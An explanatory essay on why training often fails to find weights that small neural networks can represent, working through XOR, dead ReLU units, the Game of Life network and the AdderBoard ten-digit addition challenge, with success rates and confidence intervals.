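# Why training often fails to find a solution that a small neural network can represent

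## What it means for a network to represent a task and to learn it

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Training automatically changes those numbers, a little at a time, to make the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network can represent a task if some setting of the numbers performs it, and it can learn the task if training reaches such a setting. For some small networks, a person can write down numbers that solve the task exactly, but training from a random start seldom or never finds them.

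### Units, weights and training

A network consists of simple parts called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds an adjustable number called the *bias*, and passes the total through a fixed *activation function*. (From here on, "weights" includes biases, except where the difference matters.) The usual activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without this bend at zero, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The units between input and output are *hidden units*. As *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains, the training examples specify what the output should be but not what the hidden units should compute.

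The *loss* is a single number for how wrong the network is. A common choice is the mean squared error: take the gap between output and correct answer on each example, square it, and average. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and *gradient descent* moves every weight a small step against its slope, over and over:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

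Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. In a network of linear units with no hidden layer, that is enough to find the best weights, because the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. With hidden units, this is no longer guaranteed. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) acknowledged this in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that set out back-propagation, the standard way of computing all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

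Their report also explains why training starts from small random weights. If all the weights start equal, every hidden unit gets the same error signal and its weights change in the same way, so the units stay identical. Random starting weights prevent this. A computer draws them from a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different weights.

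### Representable and learnable

A task is *representable* (also called *realisable*) by a network if some setting of the network's weights computes it correctly. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, defines this formally for yes-or-no tasks and calls it expressibility. A task is expressible in a class of functions F if some f in F gives the right answer on every input x. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to find f. Zhao also points out that it is meaningful only once F is specified, because the class of all functions contains a correct function for every task. For neural networks, this means choosing the number of units, their arrangement in layers, and the activation function.

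A task is *learnable* by a network if a stated training procedure, with stated data and a stated budget of steps, finds correct weights with useful probability. Changing any of these conditions can change whether the task counts as learnable. For example, Rumelhart and colleagues report that Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, timed networks on a tiny logic problem and found that they needed an average of about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. A budget of 150 presentations would therefore have been enough for an average run of the larger network but not of the smaller one.

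Whether a network learns a task also depends on the training procedure. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) generated data from random five-layer logic circuits that turn one 32-bit string into another. Their method searches for weights that satisfy a large set of constraints, rather than descending a loss. With 256 or more training examples, its accuracy on unseen strings climbed towards 100%. Gradient descent on the same data, with the same cap of a million steps, showed no sign of reaching that accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the constraint method also forces the network towards sparse, gate-like weights, while the gradient runs used an ordinary network. Elser and Lal also describe those runs as baselines that others could refine. Still, the gradient runs alone are not enough to conclude that the network can't learn circuits from 256 examples.

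It helps to split a trained network's error into parts. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess error (the error above that of the best possible predictor) as a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best weights the network's design allows. Estimation error arises because data is limited, so the weights that best fit the training examples may not be the best for other inputs. Optimisation error arises because training does not find the weights that best fit the training examples.

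Bottou and Bousquet treat optimisation error as something a user can make negligible by training for longer, if computing time allows. However, their analysis of gradient methods assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The loss of a small network with hidden units need not be convex, and training can remain at a high loss however long it runs. In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also separate representation error from optimisation error, but only for the training examples. For a class of narrow networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that weights with zero training loss exist and that a region with no bad stopping points surrounds the random starting weights. They could not show that gradient descent stays inside that region.

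The split also explains why so much of the evidence comes from toy problems. If someone has constructed weights by hand that solve the task exactly, the approximation error is zero, and if the training set contains every possible input, the estimation error is also zero. Any remaining error then comes from optimisation.

The universal approximation theorem, as stated in *A Course in Machine Learning*, guarantees that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated everywhere in that region, to within any chosen tolerance, by a network with one hidden layer and a finite number of hidden units. George Cybenko proved it for one activation function, and Kurt Hornik extended it to others. Networks can represent functions of bits exactly. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes, builds AND, OR and NOT from ReLU units and combines them into any Boolean function.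 The resulting network may be large, because the general recipe in the notes can take one hidden unit for every input pattern whose answer is 1. Deciding whether a ten-bit string has an odd number of ones would take 512 hidden units this way, although a network that counts the ones needs only ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of a particular small size is enough, or that gradient descent from random weights will reach the approximating network.

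### XOR, solved by hand and missed by training

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two bits, x1 and x2, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A weighted sum of the bits plus a constant can't compute it, because the output has to rise with x2 when x1 is 0 and fall with x2 when x1 is 1, and x2 has only one weight. Such a model minimizes mean squared error over the four possible inputs by outputting 0.5 for all of them.

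Two hidden ReLU units are enough. *Deep Feedforward Networks* has this solution:

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

This is a *hand-built solution*: weights that a person worked out and set directly, which prove that the task is representable. One ReLU unit cannot represent XOR, for a reason given below, so this is also a *minimal network* for XOR, the smallest of its design known to represent the task. It has nine adjustable numbers: four weights into the hidden units, two hidden biases, two weights out, and an output bias, which here is zero. Infinitely many settings of these numbers are correct, because doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias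 while halving its outgoing weight leaves the outputs unchanged, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

Training can start the same nine numbers at unlucky values. For example, the first hidden unit might have weights −0.5 and −0.3 and bias −0.1, and the second might have weights −0.2 and −0.7 and bias −0.4. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first unit's totals are then −0.1, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9, and the second unit's are −0.4, −1.1, −0.6 and −1.3. Every total is negative, so after ReLU both hidden units output zero for all four inputs.

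What does gradient descent do with that? The slope for a weight leaving a hidden unit contains the unit's output as a factor, and the output is zero. The slope for a weight entering the unit contains the slope of ReLU as a factor, and that is zero too wherever the total is negative. So none of the eight weights and biases in or around the hidden units moves, on this step or any later one. Only the output bias b can change. The network now outputs b for every input, and its loss is

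(b² + (1 − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²) / 4 = b² − b + 1/2

which is lowest at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. From b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, b goes to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and creeps up towards 0.5. Training has ended up with the same answer as the model that had no hidden units. A small nudge to any weight won't help either, because the totals stay negative, and this makes the resting place a simple case of a spurious local minimum: weights that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere.

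Suppose the biases start at zero, a common choice, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. A hidden unit is then dead on all four inputs if both its weights are negative, which has probability 1/4 (software normally takes the slope of ReLU at exactly zero to be zero). Both units are dead in one start out of sixteen, but one dead unit is enough to make training fail, because the other can't solve the task alone. Its totals for 00 and 11 add up to the same sum as its totals for 01 and 10, so the totals for the two inputs that need a 1 can't both be above, or both below, the totals for the two that need a 0. A ReLU's output never falls as its total rises, so its outputs can't separate the two pairs either. At least one unit is dead with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, so plain gradient descent on this network must fail from about 44% of random starts, not counting runs that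 go wrong later.

Dead units also occur in bigger networks. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines a neuron as dead if it outputs zero for every input in the domain, a layer as dead if all its neurons are, and a network as dead if any of its layers is. According to *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021), the probability that a randomly initialized ReLU network is dead before training tends to one as the number of layers grows and to zero as the layers widen. Units can also die during training. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, studied this in image-recognition networks and in a simplified model of one unit, and concluded that it can happen however the weights are initialized.

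### The claim of 1986 and how to test it

Rumelhart and colleagues, who made back-propagation famous, knew that training could get stuck but, after many simulations, thought the danger minor. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training failed twice. Both failures occurred in the network with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and both ended at the same place, with an output of 0.5 for two of the four inputs. Further training only made the weights larger.

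Their units used the logistic function instead of ReLU. It is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope gets small but never reaches zero. They noticed that on nearly every hard problem the hidden units first switched off, because early in training the random connections raise the error as often as they lower it, and a constant 0.5 is the safest output. A logistic unit that has switched off still gets a small gradient and can recover, whereas a dead ReLU can't. That probably explains part of the difference between their two failures and the 7/16 above.

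The one task found to cause trouble reliably was adding two two-bit numbers. A minimal network can do this with two hidden units, one for each carry, with one feeding the other, but training failed about half the time. The network learns the lowest bit of the sum first and may use the wrong hidden unit for it, which leaves the other hidden unit without access to the carry it needs. The network then gets every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it answers 4. With one extra hidden unit, training always succeeded.

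Rumelhart and colleagues treated the adder as an exception. They admitted that they had no guarantee of finding a solution to every solvable problem, but concluded that in practice their method "leads to solutions in virtually every case". The report became a book chapter the following year, in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) called the apparently fatal problem of local minima "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks". Later experiments tested that claim. The adder failures occurred in a network with no spare units, which suggests where the claim might fail.

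To test fairly whether training misses a solution that a network can represent, researchers first set the weights by hand and check the outputs, on every input if there are few enough. They then train the same design from many seeds, holding everything else fixed. The *success rate* is the share of runs that end in a correct solution. Researchers have done both for a 25-parameter network that computes the Game of Life, for instance. The success rate depends on what counts as correct. If the answer is 1, an output of 0.6 passes when outputs are rounded but fails when the error must be below 0.01. Exact success on every input is the natural standard when the hand-built weights meet it, so a network that gets 15 of 16 sums right counts as a failure.

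A success rate from a handful of runs is a rough estimate, and many of these studies have only a handful. The 1985 report does not even give the totals behind "hundreds" and "about half". A confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. The simplest formula behaves badly for small counts (for no successes in ten runs it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten runs had proved the thing impossible), so a better choice is the one the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a share p of successes in n runs, its ends are

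[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Take 3 successes in 20 runs. The observed rate is 15%, and the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. If a second design succeeds in 7 runs out of 20, its interval is about 18% to 57%, which overlaps the other one a good deal, so twenty runs of each are too few to say that the second design is better. No successes in ten gives 0% to 28%. A network that never learned the task in ten attempts might still learn it from one seed in four.

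## A 25-parameter network that can play the Game of Life but rarely learns it

In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) worked out weights that let a 25-parameter network play Conway's Game of Life perfectly. They then trained the same design from 64 random initializations, and it learned the game in three of them.

### The rules and the task

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together at each step under one fixed rule. Each cell has a state c, which is 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. N is the number of live cells among its eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A live cell survives if N is 2 or 3 and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes to life if N is 3 and stays dead otherwise.

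The network receives a board and has to output the board n steps later. If n is 2 or more, the training data doesn't include the boards in between.

For n = 1 the problem is very small. A cell's next state depends on nine bits, the cell itself and its neighbours, so there are 512 possible patterns, 140 of which lead to a live cell. Since only N and c matter, the 512 patterns reduce to 18 cases. Whatever goes wrong in Springer and Kenyon's runs, the rule is not hard to infer from examples. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) treats every cell and its neighbours as a separate training example, and with this approach a look-up table, a decision tree and a neural network could each learn to predict the game perfectly from a few observed steps.

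In an interview for TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020), Springer gave two reasons for choosing the game. A solution is already known, which is rarely true of the tasks people train networks on. Success is also unambiguous, because a network that gets even one cell wrong has not learned the rule.

### Weights that play the game

The network is convolutional: it applies the same small set of weights at every position on the board. Its first layer has two units, or filters, each of which takes in a 3-by-3 patch of cells. In Springer and Kenyon's solution both filters give every neighbour a weight of 1, and they differ in the weight of the centre cell and in the bias:

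crowding = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

support = ReLU(N + c − 2)

A third unit combines them:

next = ReLU(−10 · crowding + support)

The support filter is positive when the patch holds at least three live cells, the minimum for a cell to be alive at the next step. The crowding filter is at least 1 when the cell has four or more live neighbours, and the factor of −10 then cancels the support.

| N | c | Crowding | Support | −10 · crowding + support | Next state |
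|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | 0 |

The remaining cases follow from these. With no live neighbours, both filters output zero, and each live neighbour beyond the fourth lowers the total by another 9. The 0.1 is there to lower the total from 2 to exactly 1 when a live cell has three live neighbours.

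The last unit passes the result through the logistic function, also called a sigmoid, which pushes it close to 0 or 1. With a weight of 20 and a bias of −10, for example, an input of 0 becomes about 0.00005 and an input of 1 becomes about 0.99995.

The two filters have nine weights and a bias each, for 20 parameters. The unit that combines them has two weights and a bias, and the sigmoid unit has one weight and a bias, so the total is 20 + 3 + 2 = 25. A network that predicts n steps ahead has n copies of the first two layers, with 23 parameters per copy, and a single sigmoid unit at the end. It has 23n + 2 parameters, or 48 for two steps and 117 for five.

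The network is minimal only for this design. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) note in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* that a smaller network is possible with shortcut connections between layers, or with unconventional layers or activation functions. Other weights also work in the same design. As with XOR, the output stays the same if a filter is scaled up and its outgoing weight is scaled down to match, or if the two filters swap places. Training usually fails to find any of these solutions.

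### Sixty-four starts for each size

Springer and Kenyon trained each size of network from 64 random sets of starting weights on a million random boards. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that smooths the slopes over recent steps and gives each weight its own step size. A run counted as a success only if the network learned the exact rule.

They also widened the network. At overcompleteness m, the first layer has 2m filters instead of two and the next layer has m units instead of one, so a one-step network has 2m² + 22m + 1 parameters. The parameter counts below are calculated from this design.

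| Steps ahead | Parameters at m = 1 | Width at which success passed 50% | Parameters at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | m = 3 | 85 |
| 2 | 48 | m = 4 | 453 |
| 3 | 71 | none up to m = 24 | more than 24,865 |
| 4 | 94 | none up to m = 24 | more than 36,457 |
| 5 | 117 | none up to m = 24 | more than 48,049 |

The minimal one-step network succeeded in 3 of 64 training runs, or 4.7%, with a Wilson interval of about 1.6% to 13%. Even at the top of that range, roughly seven in eight runs would fail on a task that the network can represent exactly.

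A shortage of data can't explain the one-step failures. A million boards of 32 by 32 cells contain about a billion examples of the rule. With 38% of the cells alive, a density that Springer and Kenyon found makes training more likely to succeed, the rarest of the 512 patterns (all nine cells alive) would still appear about 170,000 times. Estimation error is therefore close to zero. The hand-built weights all but rule out approximation error, which leaves optimisation error.

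The failures at three or more steps may be partly failures to generalize. A cell's state two steps ahead depends on a block of 5 by 5 cells, which has about 34 million possible patterns. Three steps ahead, it depends on a block of 7 by 7 cells, which has more than 500 trillion, and a million training boards contain only a tiny fraction of them. A network could in principle fit all its training boards and still have the wrong rule. Stacked copies of the hand-built network, however, would predict every board correctly.

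Success did not consistently fall as the number of steps rose from three to four to five, as one would expect if every added step made the task harder. Springer and Kenyon have no explanation for the order. With 64 runs at each size, chance may account for some of it.

The Game of Life produces intricate behaviour from simple boards, but it is deterministic, and the network has enough layers to compute it one step at a time. Bibin and Dereventsov suspect that long predictions fail because the game is so unpredictable, but one of their comparisons suggests a more specific difficulty. They trained a two-step network that applied the same 23 parameters twice, so it had no more parameters to learn than a one-step network, and any correct one-step solution would also have solved the two-step task. With Adam and random boards, 8 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 24 of 100 for the one-step network.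 Extra parameters can't explain that difference. The likelier cause is that training doesn't supply the middle board, so the training signal for the first step has to pass back through a second step that is itself still wrong.

### How much the rate depends on the set-up

Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, trained the minimal ReLU network again and had no successes in 16 runs. At first sight this looks worse than 3 in 64, but the two results are compatible. If the true success rate were 4.7%, the chance of sixteen failures in a row would be

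(1 − 0.047)¹⁶ ≈ 0.46

or nearly an even bet. Taken alone, 0 of 16 gives an interval from 0% to 19%, which contains the whole of the interval from the earlier experiment. The two set-ups were not identical either. Ahmed and Davis started from boards with half the cells alive, joined opposite edges of the board so that it wrapped around, and stopped a run once the network had been perfect for two updates in a row.

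Bibin and Dereventsov's 24 successes in 100 one-step runs are harder to reconcile with 3 in 64. The interval for their result is about 17% to 33%, which lies entirely above the earlier one. Their network was nearly the same, with two filters and one combining ReLU unit, but it lacked the final sigmoid unit and so had only 23 parameters. They also tuned the learning rate, trying seven values with 100 runs each and keeping the best. This inflates their success rate a little, because they tuned on the same random boards that they used for the final runs, but probably not enough to account for the whole difference. It is unclear which of the differences in setup mattered. They tried ten training algorithms on this network with random boards, and success rates ranged from 3% to 24%, with Adam the highest. None of their networks learned the game at three or more steps under any setting.

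A change of set-up can therefore raise the 4.7% several times over and still leave three runs in four failing.

In a personal notebook from September 2020, *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, the choice of training algorithm made a larger difference. The network again had two filters and 23 parameters, but it used sigmoid units throughout and trained on all 512 patterns, one at a time. Adam sometimes succeeded after a few hundred passes through the patterns and sometimes stayed stuck for thousands. Ordinary gradient descent, updating after each pattern, converged reliably within 200 passes. The number of runs isn't reported, so this result is only suggestive. The author didn't know why Adam failed, but noticed that the two filters usually ended up doing the same job.

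In the trained weights printed in the notebook, one filter gives each neighbour a weight of about 4.2 and the centre cell only 0.2, with a bias of −15.2, so it switches on at four or more live neighbours. The other has weights of about −3.6 for the neighbours and −3.4 for the centre, with a bias of 8.6, so it switches on when the patch holds fewer than three live cells. The output unit then outputs a live cell unless either filter is on. When training succeeds on this task, it can therefore find much the same solution that a person would write down. The hand-built network also uses one filter to detect too many live neighbours, but its second filter detects enough live cells instead of too few.

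### What could be stopping it

The success rate doesn't show why runs fail, but part of the reason may be dead units, described earlier for XOR. All the information in the minimal network passes through the single ReLU unit that combines the two filters. The filter outputs are never negative. If both weights into the combining unit start negative and its bias starts at zero, its total can't rise above zero on any board, so it always outputs zero. No gradient then reaches the 23 parameters before the sigmoid unit, and only the final bias can change.

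With random signs, this happens in a quarter of initializations. Such a network gives every cell the same output. The output that minimizes mean squared error is the share of cells alive at the next step, which is about 0.37 for boards that start with 38% of cells alive. This rounds to dead for every cell, which is right about 63% of the time. Springer and Kenyon did see networks collapse to all-dead predictions.

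But a quarter of starts is far less than 95%. The filters rarely start dead, since with zero biases all nine weights would have to be negative, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Units could still die later in training, but when Ahmed and Davis replaced ReLU with a leaky version, which still passes a small gradient when a unit's total is negative, only 4 of 16 runs succeeded. Dead units probably account for some of the failures, but something else must stop many of the runs.

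Springer and Kenyon favour an explanation from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network succeeds because one of its many small subnetworks starts with lucky weights. A minimal network has no spare subnetworks, so its only chance is to start with lucky weights itself. This explanation fits the rise in success with width, and also their finding that changing the sign of a single weight can make a near-minimal network fail to learn. But a wider network is also less likely to lose all its combining units at once, and it has more directions in which the loss might fall. The success rates by width can't distinguish between these explanations.

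Ahmed and Davis attribute the failures to a poor match between ReLU, which never falls as its input rises, and the Game of Life's rule, which makes a cell live only when its count of live neighbors is neither too low nor too high. They reject the view that training is a lucky search. Several other activation functions did far better in networks of the same or nearly the same size, so small size alone doesn't make training fail on this task. It is still unclear which property of those functions helps.

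Work on other cellular automata suggests that Life's rule is not unusually hard for a network with more capacity than it needs. A rule for cells with two states and eight neighbours assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 512 possible patterns of a cell and its neighbours, so there are 2⁵¹² such rules, and most have no description as short as Conway's. Gilpin (2019) showed that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton, built one for Life by hand, and trained large networks on randomly chosen rules. These networks learned the rules from recordings of the automata running, and when the layers were very wide, training progressed almost identically each time it was repeated. Simpler rules tended to produce networks whose layers specialized, while more complex rules produced shallower representations.

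To train reliably, those networks needed many more parameters than the rule requires. According to Ahmed and Davis, Gilpin used eleven layers after the one that reads the neighbourhood, compared with two in the hand-built Life network, and needed that depth for training to converge consistently. Springer and Kenyon widened their networks and kept the number of layers fixed for each task. Neither result shows whether the extra parameters are needed for ReLU networks in general or only for the training procedures used.

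## Ten-digit addition: hand-set transformers against trained ones

Early in 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone as a challenge called AdderBoard, which has separate tables for trained networks and "hand-coded" ones, whose weights are set by hand. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded entry had 10.

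AdderBoard compares networks with different designs, whereas the Game of Life experiments trained the same 25-parameter design that Springer and Kenyon had solved by hand. The difference between AdderBoard's hand-set and trained transformers may therefore not come only from having to find the weights by training.

### What the network has to do

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. If a and b are the digits of the two numbers and c is the carry into a column, the output digit z and the next carry are

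z_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

The network has to line up the digits by place value, add them, and pass on carries. Carries are the difficult part because a column whose digits add to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry from the ones column passes through every other column.

Long chains are rare in random sums, though. The chance that a carry runs through three or more such columns in a row is about 7 × 0.45 × 0.001, or 0.3%. A network that got every one of those sums wrong could still pass the 99% threshold. The leading entries in both tables get every test sum right. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, out of 10²⁰ possible pairs, so a perfect score shows that errors are rare but can't rule them out.

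A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly digits. It holds a short list of numbers for each token, with a code for the token's position mixed in. In an *attention* step, each position takes a weighted average of the lists at its own and earlier positions. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches a "key" computed at each of those positions. Several attention steps can run side by side, and each is called a head. Ordinary hidden units then process the result, and the network gives every possible next token a score. The network adds the highest-scoring token to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one.

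AdderBoard requires this token-by-token output and bans code that handles carries outside the network. Feeding the output back in makes carrying much easier if the network writes the sum from right to left, because it can then find each carry from the previous column's two input digits and output digit, however long the chain of carries. Let s be the sum of those input digits and o the output digit. Then s − o is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. For example, 4 + 5 with an incoming carry gives 10, so the network writes 0, and s − o = 9 − 0 = 9 shows that the column produced a carry.

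### Five parameters set by hand

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a five-parameter network that uses this trick. In October 2026, an AI agent designed the network in eight minutes from the rules alone and set the five values directly. Ganesan reports that the previous record was 10 parameters under strict counting, with a disputed entry at 6.

The network represents each digit d as an angle of 36° × d. Each input number takes up ten places and a zero follows it, so matching digits are eleven places apart. The position code repeats every eleven places, which lets one attention head pick out the two digits of the current column and average them. Doubling the average gives their sum. A second head looks at the previous column and computes (s − o)/3, and a gate turns this into a carry of 0 or 1. The score for each candidate digit k is then

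cos( 36° × (sum + carry − k) )

which is highest when k is the last digit of the total. If the digits are 7 and 5 with a carry of 1, the angle is 13 × 36° = 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the angle for 3. The circle closes after ten steps, so the network needs no extra part to drop the tens.

The five parameters are the 36° angle, the sharpness of the attention, the factor of two, and the sharpness and threshold of the carry gate. With these values, the network answered all 10,010 test sums correctly on three test seeds. With random values, its accuracy was zero, so the design alone can't add. But the design still supplies a lot: the eleven-place period, the columns each head attends to, and the cosine.

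None of that counts towards the five parameters. AdderBoard counts only unique parameters, so a number the network uses in several places counts once. It counts learned position codes but not fixed ones. In a later session, Ganesan's agents reduced the count to one by writing the other four weights into the program as constants. A stricter counter, which includes constants that act as weights, returned the count to five.

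Other hand-coded networks work differently. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes one with 36 parameters that treats each number as a whole. It gives each digit a tenth of the weight of the digit before it, so the weighted average of the digits is proportional to the number. The network then writes the sum from left to right, choosing at each step the largest digit that doesn't exceed what remains of the sum. The whole sum has to fit in one internal value, which takes at least eleven decimal digits of precision, so the network runs in double precision.

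The same essay shows that a parameter count depends on the counting rules. The network has 95 non-zero weights, or 36 if weights that merely copy a value don't count. Reusing some of its digit codes would reduce the total to 28, and further changes to the design and the counting rules would reduce it to about 12. The *TinyAdder* code files include a nine-parameter version, described there as pushing the rules.

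### How the trained record fell to 57

The models in the trained table shrink from 6,080 parameters to 1,644, 777, 491, 311, 122, 83 and finally 62. Several early entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, and Papailiopoulos lists this "parameter cliff" among the challenge's findings. Later entries got every test sum right with less than a tenth as many parameters, so the cliff was evidently a limit of the early designs and training recipes.

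"Trained" also covers more than gradient descent from a random start. The rules allow any general-purpose algorithm, including evolutionary search, and the 275-parameter entry began as a cut-down version of a trained 311-parameter network.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported a network with 57 parameters, all learned from random starting values. It has one layer and one attention head, and it writes the sum from right to left. Each position holds five numbers, two for the digit and three for the position. The table below lists the network's learned parameters. The right-hand column, calculated from the design, shows how many numbers the same network would need without shared weights or formulas.

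| Part | Learned parameters | Numbers if written out in full |
|---|---|---|
| Digit codes, for input and output | 3 | 40 |
| Position codes for the ten digit places | 0 | 30 |
| Position codes for the separators, end mark and final carry | 6 | 12 |
| Queries and keys | 13 | 24 |
| One matrix with three jobs | 10 | 30 |
| Attention output | 10 | 25 |
| Weights into the two hidden units | 10 | 10 |
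| Normalization | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 186 |

The digits lie at equal steps along an arc of a circle, so a radius, a starting angle and a step size determine all ten codes. Larger digits sit higher on the arc, so when attention gives equal weight to the two digits in a column, the height of their average reflects their sum. The interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows this for a slightly larger version of the network.

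Training produced a step of about 7.7°, which spreads the digits over an arc of only 69°. The formula also allows a step of 36°, which would spread them around a full circle, as in the five-parameter network.

The attention weights depend only on the position codes. Queries and keys share one matrix of twelve weights, and a thirteenth parameter rotates the queries relative to the keys. Without the rotation, any two positions would match each other equally strongly in both directions. The attention output is then multiplied by a matrix formed from a column of five numbers and a row of five, which takes ten parameters instead of the 25 in a full matrix. Two hidden units then detect carries. With only one, the network predicted about 60% of tokens correctly.

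The network uses the same ten-parameter matrix to turn digit codes into the values that attention averages, to map the hidden units' results back into the five-number list, and to convert the final list into a point that it compares with the ten digit codes. Normalization rescales the list to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and all three normalization steps use the same five factors.

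Zarechnev reached this design in twelve steps, starting from somebody else's 242-parameter network. Sometimes the trained weights suggested the next step. In the 74-parameter version, for instance, one row of the query matrix had fallen almost to zero, so Zarechnev removed it. But several forms of sharing failed when the list had six numbers and worked when it had five:

| Change | Six numbers, 170 parameters | Five numbers, 74 parameters or fewer |
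|---|---|---|
| Same normalization factors in all three places | Failed (61.5%) | Worked |
| Attention output as column times row | Failed (0.08%) | Worked |
| One matrix for attention values and final output | Failed (94% error) | Worked |
| No biases in the hidden layer | Failed to converge | Worked |

Zarechnev concludes that every assumption needs retesting at each new size. The table supports that as practical advice, but it doesn't show that having fewer numbers made the difference, because the step from six numbers to five also replaced two attention heads with one, cut the number of tokens from fourteen to ten, and introduced the arc formula for digits.

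Chance may also have contributed to the failures. Zarechnev estimates that at 75 parameters, under the older training recipe, only about one seed in ten succeeded. If the rate at 170 parameters was similar, five attempts at a harmless change would all fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The write-up doesn't give the number of seeds tried for each failed change.

Training heavily on long carries raised the success rate, and all three seeds then succeeded at 74 parameters. Zarechnev calls this 100% of seeds, but the Wilson interval for three successes in three runs is 44% to 100%. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev's code page, published under the name evindor, lists one successful seed, 777. That run began to get whole sums right only around step 44,000 of 60,000, so it would have counted as a failure if training had stopped at 40,000 steps.

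### Does the ratio measure a discoverability gap?

Zarechnev compares the 57 parameters with hand-coded networks of 36 to 40 and calls the difference a "discoverability gap". The ratio, 1.43, is meant to be what gradient descent pays for not knowing the solution in advance. It depends heavily on which hand-coded network goes into it:

| Trained parameters | Hand-coded parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
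| 57 | 40, used by Zarechnev | 1.43 |
| 57 | 36 | 1.58 |
| 62, AdderBoard in April | 10, AdderBoard in April | 6.2 |
| 57 | 5, Ganesan in October | 11.4 |

The first, second and last rows have the same trained network, so training can't have become harder between them. People and coding agents found smaller hand-coded networks. Each record shows that a network of that size is enough, but nobody has proved that either size is the smallest possible. The ratio between the trained and hand-coded records can therefore rise or fall as people put more work into either one.

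The ratio also depends on the counting rule. If we count every non-zero number separately, even when it is shared or generated by a formula, MicroAdder has about 180 and the 36-parameter network has 95, a ratio of roughly 1.9.

A later competition run by the investment firm Paradigm counts parameters more strictly. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the count includes frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trainable parameters, though shared weights still count only once. MicroAdder has ten frozen numbers, four that define its position codes and six zeros, and storing them as parameters would raise its count from 57 to 67. Paradigm asks entrants to train their networks, but none of its seven automatic checks tests where the weights came from. A hand-coded network could pass them, so a ranking under these rules wouldn't necessarily measure training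 either.

The ratio also leaves out the work of designing the trained network. Zarechnev took the rotation between queries and keys from a hand-coded network. The fixed position codes resemble values that training had found earlier. The 74-parameter network learned a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17, and its successors have 3.5 and 0.15 built in. Gradient descent found the 57 values that are counted, but a person or an earlier training run had already found part of the solution, which the parameter count excludes.

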